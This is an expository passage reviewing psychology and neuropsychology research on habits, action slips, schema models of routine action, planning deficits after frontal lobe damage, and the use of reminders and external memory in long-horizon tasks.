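1. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar type. This brings to mind which signs matter, what to expect next and a typical response.
2. If the response obviously fits, the commander carries it out.
3. If there is some doubt, the commander imagines carrying it out in this particular place. If it works, the commander goes ahead. If it nearly works, the commander adjusts it, and if it fails, the commander tries the next most typical response.
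4. If events don't match expectations, the commander looks again at what kind of situation it is.

In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant who had to rescue a semiconscious woman lying across the metal supports of a sign below a road bridge. The lieutenant thought of using a rescue harness, but imagined sitting her up to fasten it and realised she might fall. Fastening it from behind would have bent her back dangerously, and a rescue strap had the same problems. The lieutenant then imagined sliding a firefighter's ladder belt under her and lifting her with it. The plan seemed sound, so the crew tried it. But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and she slipped through it. Luckily, a firefighter on a ladder below caught her.

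The lieutenant considered four options but never compared them, and took the first that seemed good enough. This takes much less work than imagining how all four would play out and ranking them. It still involves looking ahead, so the 80% figure doesn't mean commanders made 80% of their decisions without any simulation. The quality of the simulation also depended on what the lieutenant thought to include, and the lieutenant left out the size of the belt.

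The figure depends on what commanders remembered and how the researchers classified it. The commanders already knew how each incident had ended, and they may have forgotten an option they had rejected within a second, or compared options without being aware of it. Chase and Simon thought that a chess player's perception of the board was probably too fast for the player to describe accurately, and the same could be true of a commander's first look at a fire. The interviews also provide little evidence about whether commanders would have done better by comparing more options.

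The chess and fire studies suggest that experience changes what people search, when they search and how much. Experts often start from a better option, check it when something seems wrong, and can look much further ahead than a novice when a problem demands it. A few difficult decisions can determine how a game or a project turns out, and experts may search most when making those. Someone who watched an expert for an ordinary hour might therefore see almost no search and wrongly conclude that the expert hardly needs it.

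## Diary studies of habits and action slips

Much of the work on a long project is ordinary activity, such as opening the draft, looking up a reference or driving to the archive. Planning games and interviews with experts leave most of this out. To study it, psychologists have asked volunteers to record what they are doing at set moments of the day, or to write down each time they did something they hadn't meant to do.

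### How much of a day runs on habit

In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) gave students watches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing and thinking, how often they did that activity, and whether they usually did it in the same place. The researchers counted an activity as a habit if a student did it nearly every day and usually in the same place. Habits made up 35% of activities in a first study of 70 students and 43% in a second study of 209. The second figure may be higher because students in that study could list several activities at once, and so included more of the things they did with little attention.

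Students often thought about something else while performing habits. In the first study, their thoughts were unrelated to the activity 60% of the time during habits, compared with 29% during other activities. The gap was smaller in the second study, at 51% and 36%. Even during habits, students thought about the activity at least 40% of the time, which Wood and colleagues interpret as occasional monitoring.

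Defining habit by frequency and place doesn't separate it from repeated choice. A student who writes at the same desk every day might still decide each morning whether to work. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) therefore asked about automatic behaviour directly in *How habitual is everyday life?*, sending prompts to the phones of 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week. Participants reported what they were doing, how far they had started it without thinking, how far they were doing it automatically, and whether they had meant to do it.

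By these reports, habit started 65% of actions and helped people carry out 88%, while 76% of actions matched people's intentions. According to the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), 46% of actions were both started by habit and intended, so habit started about 19% of all actions without a matching intention. The two research teams measured different things, so the 65% doesn't mean that people have become more habitual since 2002.

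In *What is habit and how can it be used*, Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024) use the example of a shower to distinguish starting an action by habit from carrying it out by habit. Waking up may prompt someone to shower without deciding to. Once the water is running, finishing each step prompts the next. Either can happen without the other, since a person can decide to shower and then wash out of habit, or step in out of habit and then pay attention to washing.

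Rebar and colleagues found that people started exercise by habit more often than they started other activities, but carried it out by habit less often. Writing a thesis is probably similar. Nobody can write a chapter purely by habit, but a student may sit down to work at nine without having to decide to. Gardner and colleagues argue that habit can start even complicated activities. Someone who works five days a week for four years has to start about a thousand times, so it helps if most of those starts take no effort.

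The 88% figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it covers actions people carried out "at least partly on autopilot", as Rebar explains in *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought* (2025). A student who is thinking hard about a sentence still types it by habit. The figure is also a share of sampled moments, and some moments matter far more than others. A thesis may depend heavily on a few hours spent choosing the question, and six prompts a day will usually miss those hours. They will also miss most very short habits, such as locking a door.

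People in these studies also have to report on something they do without noticing. *A Systematic Review Examining the Relationship Between Habit and Physical Activity Behavior* questions the validity of the usual habit questionnaires for this reason. People may underestimate how much they do by habit. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, researchers followed the coffee drinking of 112 American students. The strength of a student's habit predicted coffee drinking at least as well as inner states such as mood, yet the students emphasised the inner states when explaining it. The intention figure is uncertain too. Rebar describes the intention question as asking how much people had wanted to do what they were doing, and someone can want to do a thing without having decided to do it.

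### Slips in familiar surroundings

Action slips are useful evidence because people only have to notice that they did the wrong thing, not judge whether their behaviour was automatic. In a study published in 1979, the psychologist James Reason asked 35 volunteers to keep a diary of their slips for two weeks. They recorded more than 400, or about six a week each. One person went to get the car out but, while passing through the back porch, put on boots and a jacket for gardening. Another started pouring a second kettle of water into a pot of freshly made tea. In the largest group of slips, about 40%, people forgot what they had just done or had meant to do.

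*A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals* (2007) repeated the exercise for one week with 189 people, who recorded an average of 6.4 slips each. The number varied a lot between people (standard deviation 4.9), but those who felt more stressed did not record more slips. The true average is probably higher, since people may not notice a slip or may forget to write it down. Even so, slips seem rare compared with the number of things people do by habit. If someone performs 1,000 small habitual actions a day, 6.4 slips a week is about one in every 1,100.

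Slips happen mostly when people do familiar things in familiar places while thinking about something else. Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, regards them as a side effect of being able to act automatically. More attention doesn't always help, because it can disrupt a practised action. For example, someone running down stairs two at a time could trip if they concentrate on their feet.

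Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined about 1,000 slips and sorted them by what had gone wrong in producing the action. The explanation relies on schemas, which are stored patterns for familiar action sequences. Intending to drive home activates a schema for the whole journey, which activates smaller schemas for steering, braking and following the route. Each of these waits until the situation matches its conditions, and then runs without further thought. Norman identified three places where this process can fail:

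| Where it fails | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | The person misreads the situation or has too vague an idea of the action | Typing the word "edit" while a text editor is waiting for commands, and so destroying the manuscript |
| Activating schemas | An unwanted schema becomes active, or a needed one fades | Going to the bedroom to dress for dinner, undressing and getting into bed |
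| Triggering schemas | An active schema runs at the wrong time, mixes with another or never runs | Saying "sweeter hitch" instead of "heater switch" |

The person who ends up in bed has made a capture error, in which a strong habit takes over from the intended action. In Norman's example, a driver going from the university to the fish shop follows most of the usual route home and has to remember to turn off at one junction. If the intention to turn is too weak when the driver reaches the junction, the driver stays on the usual route and gets home without any fish.

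Norman and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called the process that chooses between schemas contention scheduling. Schemas gain activation from the person's intentions and from what the person sees. Schemas that need the same hands or eyes suppress each other, so a small lead in activation grows until one schema runs. When no routine fits, or the person has to override one, a separate supervisory system can add activation to the schema the person needs.

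An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the driver's mistake. Suppose that, after years of driving home, the sight of the junction gives "go straight on" an activation of 0.6. It gives "turn off for fish" only 0.1, but a fresh intention adds 0.7. The total is 0.8, so the driver turns. After ten minutes of conversation with a passenger, the intention might add only 0.3. The total is then 0.4, so the driver goes straight on. If a shopping bag on the dashboard added another 0.3, the total would be 0.7 and the driver would turn.

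The driver doesn't simulate an evening with fish and an evening without, so this isn't mental search. It also takes very little memory. If the journey has twenty junctions and nineteen are the same as usual, the driver has to keep only one in mind. But at that junction, the habit pulls the wrong way. The same thing can happen in a long project. A researcher who has always analysed data from one clinic may run the usual script on data from a second clinic that records weight in pounds, and get wrong results even though every step runs smoothly.

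### Two models of making a hot drink

Norman described schemas as a hierarchy, with large ones activating smaller ones. Psychologists have disagreed about whether the brain needs to store such a hierarchy, and two computer models illustrate the two positions.

In 2000, Richard Cooper and Shallice published a model of contention scheduling that simulates making a mug of instant coffee. Its schema for the whole task was divided into goals, such as sweetening the coffee, and each goal had lower-level schemas for different ways of achieving it, such as using sugar from a packet or from a bowl. Schemas received activation from the level above and from objects in view. The most active of the competing schemas ran until it achieved its goal, then switched off so that another could take over. The model normally made coffee correctly. When Cooper and Shallice added random noise or weakened the influence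 of the higher levels, it left out steps, repeated them or used the wrong object. These errors resemble ordinary slips and, with more severe disruption, the behaviour of some patients with brain damage.

Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut published a rival model in 2004 that has no built-in schemas or goals. It is a recurrent neural network, so its internal state at each step feeds into the next. At each step, it combines its previous state with descriptions of the object it is looking at and the object it is holding, then produces one action. Botvinick and Plaut trained it on complete examples of making coffee and tea, adjusting its connections when its actions differed from the examples. It then performed both tasks correctly without help. *Habits in Dual Process Models* (2023) illustrates this kind of process with a person making coffee. Having just added cream and seeing the coffee turn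 lighter together prompt the person to add sugar.

When Botvinick and Plaut added noise to this network's internal state, it made slips like those people make. For example, it sometimes put cream in tea. It had learned to add sugar to both drinks, and after that step it could carry on as if it were making coffee. It made this capture error more often when its training had included more coffee than tea. With a lot of noise, its behaviour became disorganised in ways that also resembled that of patients.

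Botvinick and Plaut argued that a strict hierarchy handles small variations badly. For example, a waiter might know that one customer takes one spoonful of sugar and another takes two. A single schema for adding sugar doesn't record the difference, while separate schemas for each customer don't share what they have in common. A network can have similar internal states for similar situations, so it can reuse most of an action and vary the rest. Botvinick and Plaut also objected that Cooper and Shallice had built their hierarchy by hand, which left open how a person would learn it.

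Cooper and Shallice replied in 2006 that people can switch between ways of reaching the same goal, and that Botvinick and Plaut's network did this poorly because it had no goals. For example, a person who finds the sugar bowl empty can use a packet, even at a point in the routine where they have never used one. Cooper and Shallice ran further simulations and concluded that such flexibility requires explicit schemas and goals. Botvinick and Plaut answered that these weaknesses came from one small network and how they had trained it, and that recurrent networks in general could do much more. Neither side's simulations settle the matter, because each model succeeds on a small task its makers chose.

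For long-horizon work, it may matter more that both models complete a sequence of dependent steps without looking ahead. However, neither model found the order of the steps for making coffee by itself. Hand-built schemas supplied it in one model, and training examples supplied it in the other. Recurrent networks can also search, as the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed does. It probably learned to search because Sokoban puzzles differ from one another, whereas making coffee takes nearly the same steps every time. Writing a thesis involves both routine steps and problems that differ from one another.

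### Losing one's place

Botvinick and Plaut's model made the surprising prediction that an interruption causes more errors halfway through one part of a task than between two parts, when the person has to choose what to do next. While the model was adding sugar, it hardly mattered whether the drink was tea or coffee, so its internal states for the two drinks were very similar, and a little noise could turn one into the other. Once the sugar was in, the next step depended on the drink, and the two states had moved further apart. An interruption halfway through could therefore cause a mistake several steps later.

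In 2005, Botvinick and Lauren Bylsma tested this by asking people to make coffee repeatedly and interrupting them with a short mental task. As predicted, people made more mistakes after interruptions in the middle of a subtask than at the end of one. This supports the idea that people keep track of a routine with a memory that blurs gradually. It doesn't rule out a stored hierarchy, because a schema's activation could also fade during an interruption.

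Interruptions are more dangerous in a cockpit. NASA researchers who studied airline crews found that people interrupted during one of a series of routine tasks often go on to the next task without finishing the first. Suppose a radio call comes just as a pilot is about to set the wing flaps. Holbrook and Dismukes suggest in *Prospective Memory in Everyday Tasks* that the pilot may never have formed a separate intention to set them, because doing so was simply part of the routine. When the call ends, the pilot has no specific intention to remember, and the cockpit is full of cues for the next task. Checklists are partly a remedy for this.

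Holbrook and Dismukes also asked eight people with graduate training in psychology to keep diaries for a week. One of them forgot to put the top back on a bottle of contact lens solution, another step left to habit. Only one of the 69 reports involved an interruption, but that count is weak evidence of how common such failures are, because participants mostly recorded events they found noteworthy.

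Reason points out that people can misjudge their place after an interruption, skipping a step if they overestimate how far they had got and repeating one if they underestimate it. A long project is interrupted every night, so a student who stops halfway through correcting a data set can make either mistake the next morning unless the file shows which rows are done.

### The trouble with making habits in a laboratory

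Repetition is supposed to make an action so automatic that it continues even when it no longer serves the person's goal. Psychologists can produce this in rats by training them to press a lever for food, then making the food unattractive by letting the rats eat their fill or making them feel sick after eating it. Rats that had moderate training then press less, but rats that had long training keep pressing.

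It has been much harder to show the same thing in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist, with a separate pedal for each wrist. One group had 6 practice trials and the other had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Students who had formed a habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist, but longer practice did not make this more likely. The same was true when the researchers replaced the shock with a loud noise or used a task with rewards. The last two attempts repeated the only earlier experiment that had found the effect in people, which compared one day of training with three in 31 participants.

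Ninety-nine trials, or even three days, of training are far less practice than years of driving home. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports more success in producing habits with a game that people played on their phones in daily life. Longer training produced stronger habits. Surprisingly, however, the people who used the app most were more likely to keep acting on their goals.

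Other researchers have suggested that people form habits within a single day in these tasks, which would leave little for further training to add. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation. The earlier tasks used snacks as rewards, and a participant who is full may still want to collect snacks for later. When they used money instead, and participants lost some for each wrong response, most of the 107 people adjusted their behaviour. Three days of training again produced no more habit than one. People who had misunderstood the new rules were more likely to keep responding as before, which can be mistaken for habit. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, could not detect habits with the other standard test, in which responding starts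 to prevent the reward.

Experiments with time pressure give a clearer result. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe some in which people followed old habits when they had to respond very quickly, but the same people acted on their goals when they had longer to prepare. So people do seem to learn habits in the laboratory, and to override them when they have enough time and attention.

These findings count against the idea that enough repetition puts an action permanently under the control of habit, but they don't contradict the diary studies. In the 2025 diaries, people also intended about 70% of the actions that habit started (46 out of 65), and in those cases habit and intention lead to the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour only when the goal changes. Laboratory participants are usually paying attention at that point, because the experimenter has just told them about the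 change. The driver on the way to the fish shop has had no such reminder for an hour, so the habit of driving home only has to be stronger than an intention that the driver isn't thinking about at the junction.

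## Patients with frontal lobe damage

Habits and schemas can carry a person through the familiar parts of a project, but the driver who wants fish has to override a habit at the junction. Norman and Shallice attributed this to the supervisory system, which they linked to the frontal lobes, behind the forehead. Some people with frontal lobe damage keep their skills and memory but still fail badly at long-horizon work, which suggests that routines, notes and other outside help are not enough for it.

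An accountant known as E.V.R. had a large tumour removed from the underside of his frontal lobes at 35. Afterwards he scored above average on tests of intelligence and memory, but he went bankrupt in a business with a partner of doubtful reputation, then lost one job after another. Employers found his basic skills adequate but complained that he was late and disorganised. He needed two hours to get ready for work and could take hours to decide where to eat, driving to each restaurant to see how busy it was. *A study of the performance of patients with frontal lobe lesions* (Goel, Grafman and colleagues, 1997) quotes this description, by Eslinger and Damasio, as typical of many such patients.

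### What the supervisory system does

Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, list five situations in which schemas left to themselves are likely to go wrong:

1. planning or making a decision
2. dealing with an unexpected problem
3. doing something new or poorly learned
4. doing something dangerous or technically difficult
5. resisting a strong habit or a temptation

Even then, the supervisory system influences actions only indirectly, by adding activation to some schemas and taking it away from others. Contention scheduling, the competition between schemas, still decides which one runs. A schema that wins keeps running until it reaches its goal or something stops it, so the supervisory system has most to do when actions start and stop. Its influence fades once attention moves elsewhere. One of the two authors, for example, had decided not to take another bite of a rich dessert,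 but took it after a momentary lapse in concentration.

This kind of control is slow, and a person can apply it to only a few things at once. It can also make a practised action clumsier, because each small part has to wait to be activated separately. In Norman and Shallice's theory, long-term goals act separately through motivation, which also changes the activation of schemas, but slowly, favouring those that serve these goals. On this theory, a student could work towards a degree for years under the steady influence of motivation, with brief interventions when routine fails, without any process having to direct each step.

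The theory also predicts that when damage leaves schemas to compete without the supervisory system, people should both stick to strong habits and be easy to distract. A driver with this damage would go home without fish every time, because the habit of going straight on is a much stronger schema than stopping to buy it. If two schemas had almost the same activation, any passing sight could determine which one won.

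Patients with frontal damage show both problems. In a card-sorting test, they tend to keep using an old rule after the examiner tells them it is wrong. Shallice and Cipolotti, in *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*, describe patients who start dealing a nearby pack of cards without being asked. These findings support the theory less than they seem to, because Norman and Shallice already knew much of the clinical evidence when they wrote it. They also describe the supervisory system mainly by its jobs, and say little about how it selects which schema to strengthen.

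### The Six Elements and Multiple Errands tests

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Shallice and Burgess described three patients with head injuries that affected the front of the frontal lobes. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various tests of frontal lobe function. Yet all three had severe difficulty with two new tests that required them to organise several fairly simple tasks for themselves over 15 to 30 minutes.

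In the Six Elements test, patients had 15 minutes to work on six tasks and had to decide for themselves when to switch. In the Multiple Errands test, patients went to a shopping street near the National Hospital in London to buy things such as a brown loaf and a packet of fruit pastilles, and to collect the information they needed to send a postcard. They also had to follow rules, such as spending as little money as possible.

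The patients typically spent too long on single tasks. Fifteen minutes split equally among six tasks allows two and a half minutes for each, so someone who spends five minutes on each will get to only three, however well they do them.

Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients had formed the right intentions but could not reactivate them after a delay without a cue in front of them. Someone working through a page of sums sees the next sum and carries on, but nothing on the page prompts them to switch tasks. The driver going to the fish shop has this problem once in a journey, while a person doing the Six Elements test has it every few minutes.

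According to Shallice and Cipolotti, the patients had the rules on a card in front of them throughout. Notes can fail even when they are complete and within reach, because someone has to consult them and act on them at the right moment. A pager can deliver a note at that moment, which is one reason researchers have tried pagers with such patients.

Volle and colleagues tested the timing of intentions more directly, in an experiment that Shallice and Cipolotti review. They asked 45 patients with damage to various parts of the brain to press a key every 30 seconds while doing another task, and gave them a stopwatch. The eight patients with damage to area 10, at the very front of the frontal lobes, pressed the key about once every 48 seconds, compared with every 32 seconds for the others. These eight did normally on control tasks that didn't involve time. The delay fits the idea that they remembered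 to press the key too late, but they could also have misjudged how much time had passed and so checked the stopwatch late.

Some patients are disorganised and absent-minded in daily life but do normally on traditional tests. Burgess (2000), in *Strategy application disorder*, acknowledges that good cases of this pattern are rare, but adds that studies of larger groups confirm it. Burgess also reports that at least three frontal regions seem to contribute to different aspects of managing several tasks. If so, "the supervisory system" is probably a name for several mechanisms.

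Frontal damage can also keep people from noticing a useful shortcut. In the Hayling test, people hear a sentence with its last word missing, such as "The ship sank very close to the …", and have to complete it with an unrelated word, such as "banana". After a few sentences, healthy people often started picking an object in the room, or a word linked to their last answer, before they heard the next sentence. They then only had to check that the word didn't fit. In a study of 91 patients, those with damage towards the front of the brain used these shortcuts much less often and had more than twice the error score of healthy people. Looking round the room for a word is a simple form of cognitive offloading that was available to everyone, but these patients mostly didn't think of it.

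### Plans with no right answer

Unlike someone given a list of errands, people doing long-horizon work often have to decide what the tasks are and when the result is good enough. Goel and colleagues studied this in 1997 by asking ten men with frontal lobe damage and ten healthy people to sort out the finances of an imaginary young couple. The couple wanted to balance their budget, buy a home within two years, send their children to college in 15 to 20 years and retire in 35. Participants thought aloud, had pen and paper, and could ask the experimenter questions. The experimenter also offered to do all the calculations.

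The patients reasoned normally about particular details, but their overall plans were poor. They had trouble dividing their effort between the stages of the problem and coping without feedback or an official end point. They always stopped before they had filled in the details and met all the goals. The researchers thought four familiar problems could explain the results: poor access to knowledge about how events usually unfold, difficulty generalising from particular cases, difficulty changing to a new way of thinking, and poor judgement of whether a plan was complete. They did not conclude that the patients had lost a special planning ability.

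Goel and Grafman (2000) described an architect with an IQ of 125 who had a tumour removed from the right frontal lobe. They asked him to redesign their laboratory space and compared him with a healthy architect of similar age and education. The patient understood the task and thought it very simple. He used his professional knowledge skilfully while working out what the problem involved, but he did not begin a preliminary design until two thirds of the way through the session. He then produced three separate fragments, developed none of them, and never reached the detailed design stage.

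Goel and Grafman explained this by distinguishing two kinds of step. A vertical step makes the same idea more detailed, such as adding measurements to a plan with a central corridor. A lateral step moves to a different idea, such as replacing the corridor with one open room. They argued that lateral steps depended on the right frontal lobe, and that the architect had lost the ability to take them but could still take vertical ones. This is a lot to conclude from one patient and one comparison. The architect also spent so long on the first stage that he left little time for the others, much as the patients in the Six Elements test did. He may have been unable to develop a design, or may have failed to move on when he should have.

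Either way, he had the knowledge an architect can get from training and habit, but it wasn't enough. Someone telling him when to stop framing the problem might have helped him start earlier, but wouldn't have given him ideas to develop.

### Travel plans and tower puzzles

In a larger study, *Right BA 10 lesions impair performance on real-world planning*, Goel, Gossai and colleagues (2023) compared open-ended planning with a puzzle that psychologists often use to measure lookahead. They tested 56 Vietnam War veterans with penetrating brain injuries and 14 healthy people. Participants planned two trips, one drawing on familiar knowledge and the other on unfamiliar knowledge. They also did a tower puzzle, where the aim is to rearrange pieces on pegs in as few moves as possible.

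Eighteen of the veterans had damage to area 10 on the right side. They did worse than the healthy group at planning trips but not at the tower puzzle. Their strategies suggest this may be because they approached the trips much more concretely than the others and struggled to keep their planning abstract enough. A hypothetical patient might start planning a two-week tour by choosing a café for the first morning, before deciding which cities to visit.

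Difficulty keeping to large steps could matter a great deal to a person who looks only a few steps ahead, because the size of the steps determines how much time the plan covers. That person might look as many steps ahead as anyone else and still plan only a few days.

The familiar trip was easier for everyone, and the patients' performance dropped no more than other people's on the unfamiliar one. Goel and colleagues treat this as evidence against the influential view that frontal patients mainly have trouble with novelty. But a person who knows a place well still has to make a new plan for a new trip, so both tasks may have required the supervisory system. The comparison shows that unfamiliar facts were not the main problem, but not that these patients could cope with novelty in general.

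The 2023 patients' normal tower scores do not necessarily show that they could look ahead normally, because they may have kept a method for doing the puzzles even if their ability to search was damaged. In their 1997 paper, Goel and colleagues repeat an earlier argument that people can solve the best-known version, the Tower of Hanoi, with almost no lookahead. For example, a player can move a whole tower to another peg by moving the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction round the pegs, and making the only other legal move in between. Looking ahead may not even help unless the player notices that one piece has to move away from its goal first.

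### Four-in-a-row after brain damage

A board game tests search more directly. *Disentangling the component processes in complex planning impairments following ventromedial prefrontal lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) studied ten patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the frontal lobes near the midline. It compared how they played four-in-a-row with the play of eight patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 30 healthy people of similar age. Everyone played 40 games against computer opponents that got harder when they won and easier when they lost.

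The ventromedial patients played worse than both other groups. Their median Elo rating was about 100 points below that of patients with other damage. Ratings were lower in patients with more damage to the ventromedial area, but not in patients with more damage overall.

Holton and colleagues then fitted the model of search that van Opheusden's team had used to study practice. Ventromedial patients overlooked more of the patterns on the board than either other group did. They also searched less deeply than the patients with other damage, but the difference from healthy people was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). They may also have judged the value of patterns less well, but neither comparison was significant (p = 0.072 and 0.078), and the researchers did not count this as an effect. The study therefore supports a link between this area and search depth, but the evidence linking it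 to oversights is much stronger.

The researchers also had larger groups of patients play a game with two choices in a row, similar to the one in Keramati and colleagues' experiment. Performance did not differ between the groups. This is weak evidence about whether the ventromedial patients could plan, because no group, including the healthy one, showed clear signs of planning across the two choices. The participants were mostly in late middle age or older, and earlier studies had found less planning of this kind in older people. Players who plan in this game also earn little more than those who repeat whatever worked last time.

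### How far the goal-keeping and search can be separated

The best evidence that two abilities are separate is one group of patients who fail only a test of the first and another group who fail only a test of the second. The veterans in the 2023 study are one such group, since they made poor travel plans but scored normally on tower puzzles. For the other group, Shallice and Cipolotti cite the two largest studies of tower puzzles, with 61 and 59 patients, in which damage to the left frontal lobe caused difficulty solving them. But these studies don't establish that the patients with left-sided damage could plan a trip normally. If tower puzzles measure lookahead poorly, the comparison is also weaker evidence about search than about puzzle-solving.

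The four-in-a-row results don't fully separate search from the organisation of tasks, and the two are probably only partly separable. Holton and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with ventromedial damage also had trouble with real-world errands, so damage in one area may affect both.

Even so, the patients are strong evidence against the view that routines and outside structure are enough to finish long projects. They had written rules, a stopwatch, professional training or someone to do their sums, and they still left tasks unstarted and plans unfinished. Something in the person has to keep a goal, bring it back at the right time and plan in large enough steps. Shallice and Cipolotti conclude that the frontal lobes contain many subsystems with different functions, so this need not be one process that searches over plans for the whole project. In the Six Elements test, a mechanism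 that only brought back the thought "time to switch" would have helped a good deal without comparing any plans.

It is much less certain how common these difficulties are. Shallice and Burgess reported their three patients in 1991 because their pattern of results was unusual, and the site of the damage was clear in only one. In groups of eight or ten, one or two unusual members can make the average misleading. Brain injuries also differ in size and cause, and frontal damage tends to affect older people more. A stroke often damages several neighbouring areas that share an artery, so researchers can blame the wrong one. The 1997 and 2023 studies both recruited Vietnam veterans and may have included some of the same men, so they may not be fully independent.

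The tests also lasted minutes, or at most a session, even when the plans covered 35 years. A patient who loses track of an errand during a test might, in a real project, return to the task the next day when a colleague asks about it. E.V.R.'s difficulties lasted for years, but he had trouble choosing, organising himself and judging people, and we can't tell from his history which of these problems led him to lose his jobs.

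## Experiments on reminders and other external memory

In diary studies cited by Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022) in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, forgotten intentions made up 50–70% of everyday memory failures, far more than forgotten names or facts.

An external record helps by turning a memory task into a perceptual one. Someone who means to post a letter has to remember it while leaving the house, when nothing about the front door suggests letters. If the letter is leaning against the door, they only have to see it. A reminder works best in a place where the person will look anyway. The rule card in the Six Elements test gave patients no cue at the right moment.

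### Gilbert's circle task

Laboratory tests of delayed intentions usually forbid reminders. Gilbert (2014), in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, designed one that allows them:

1. Ten yellow circles, numbered 1 to 10, appear in a box on a screen.
2. The instructions pick out one or three special circles and say where each must go. For example, circle 7 might have to go to the left edge.
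3. The participant drags the circles in order to the bottom of the box, where they disappear.
4. On reaching circle 7, the participant has to drag it left. It looks like the others and would also disappear at the bottom, so someone who forgets simply carries on.

Participants could set a reminder by dragging circle 7 towards the left edge at the start. When they later reached circle 7, its position would show them where it had to go. Gilbert explained this trick and let participants choose whether to use it.

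In the first experiment, 100 people set more reminders when they had three special circles to remember and when an arithmetic question interrupted them. Most people either always set reminders or never did. In a second experiment, another 100 people couldn't set reminders by moving circles early. Interruptions made them forget more, which hadn't happened in the first experiment.

Two larger experiments, with 439 and 557 people, compared groups that could set reminders with groups that couldn't. Being able to set reminders helped only a little in the easier version of the task. In the harder version, people had to solve a small word puzzle before starting, and the instructions identified special circles by colour. With three special circles, people who could set reminders moved 89% of them correctly, while the others moved 80% correctly.

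These delays lasted seconds, so Gilbert also gave the people in the two larger experiments something to remember in daily life. They could earn 25 cents by visiting a web page on each of three named days over the next week. All 996 said they intended to claim all three payments, but 47% claimed none and 28% claimed all three. Small payments and lost links may explain some of this. People who had done better on the circles claimed slightly more. The correlation was 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation, but two standard tests of delayed intentions had lower correlations with the number of payments claimed.

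How often people set reminders in the circle task did not predict how many payments they claimed. The experiments show that reminders help with the task they are set for, but not that people who often set reminders get more done in daily life.

### When a reminder is worth setting

Reminders take time to set, so nobody should set one for everything. To find out whether people choose well, Gilbert's group later made reminders costly. Participants earned 10 points for each special circle they moved correctly from memory, or a smaller number if they used reminders. In some rounds the computer chose the method, which let the researchers measure each person's accuracy with both. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, calculate the payment at which the two methods earn the same as

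10 × (accuracy from memory) / (accuracy with reminders)

In the first experiment, people with no special training averaged 65% accuracy from memory and 97% with reminders. A correct response from memory was worth 10 points, so the two methods would yield the same average score if a correct response with a reminder were worth 10 × 0.65 / 0.97 = 6.7 points. At 6 points, people would average 5.8 points per circle with reminders and 6.5 from memory, so they should rely on memory. At 7 points, they would average 6.8 with reminders, so they should use them. People actually started to prefer reminders at about 5.1 points, so they used them too often and earned less than they could have.

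Underconfidence could explain most of this. Before the task, these participants expected to remember 47% of the circles, and afterwards they put their ability at 59%. Someone who remembered 47% should switch to reminders at 4.9 points, and someone who remembered 59% at 6.0. The actual switching point was between the two, so on average people chose sensibly given what they believed about their memories. Other participants predicted their score in each of five practice rounds and then learned how they had done. This cut the average bias towards reminders from 1.6 points to 0.8. A second experiment with 416 people found the same pattern, and making predictions without feedback didn't reduce the bias.

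Some of the bias has other causes. Gilbert and colleagues describe an experiment in which easy practice and praise made people overconfident, yet they still used reminders slightly too often. Paying people based on their score reduced the bias, which suggests that they use reminders partly to avoid mental effort. People also tend to stick with whichever method an experimenter made them use earlier.

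Whether people set too many reminders depends on the effort of setting them and the consequences of forgetting. In one of the studies that Gilbert and colleagues review, people forgot about 45% of intentions without reminders and 5% with them. If a calendar alert takes one minute to set and reduces the chance of forgetting by the same 40 percentage points, it is worth setting when forgetting would waste more than 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 minutes. A doctoral student who forgets to renew access to an archive could lose weeks, so a few unnecessary alerts do little harm on a long project.

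Reminders also make individual memory matter less. *Individual differences in working memory capacity predict benefits to memory* (Ball, Peper and colleagues, 2021) tested 268 students on a version of the circle task. Students with better working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, remembered more intentions unaided, but the difference disappeared when everyone used reminders. *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) found that offloading generally narrows the differences between people, especially for delayed intentions. It also found that offloading helped more when experimenters required it than when people could choose whether to do it.

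However, the experimenter had already told everyone in the circle task what to do and when. Before setting an alert, a student has to work out that access to the archive will run out and that this matters. The alert only saves the student from having to remember that conclusion.

### Searching on the screen in Tetris

In some tasks, people can also do part of the search by acting on the outside world. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes and move them sideways to fill rows. An L-shaped piece has four orientations. If players chose where to put it before touching any keys, they would need zero, one, two or three turns equally often, for an average of 1.5. Players turned pieces more than that on average, and often started about half a second after a piece appeared, probably before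 they had decided where it should go.

Kirsh and Maglio argue that Tetris players turn a piece on the screen partly to see whether it fits, because this is quicker than imagining the turn. A quarter turn can take as little as 0.1 seconds on the screen, and they estimate that it takes 0.8 to 1.2 seconds in the head. By those figures, checking the three other orientations of an L-shaped piece would take 2.4 to 3.6 seconds mentally but about 0.9 seconds on the screen, even with an extra 0.2 seconds per turn to choose the key. At top speed, a piece falls the full height of the board in 3 seconds, so a player who relied on imagination might run out of time.

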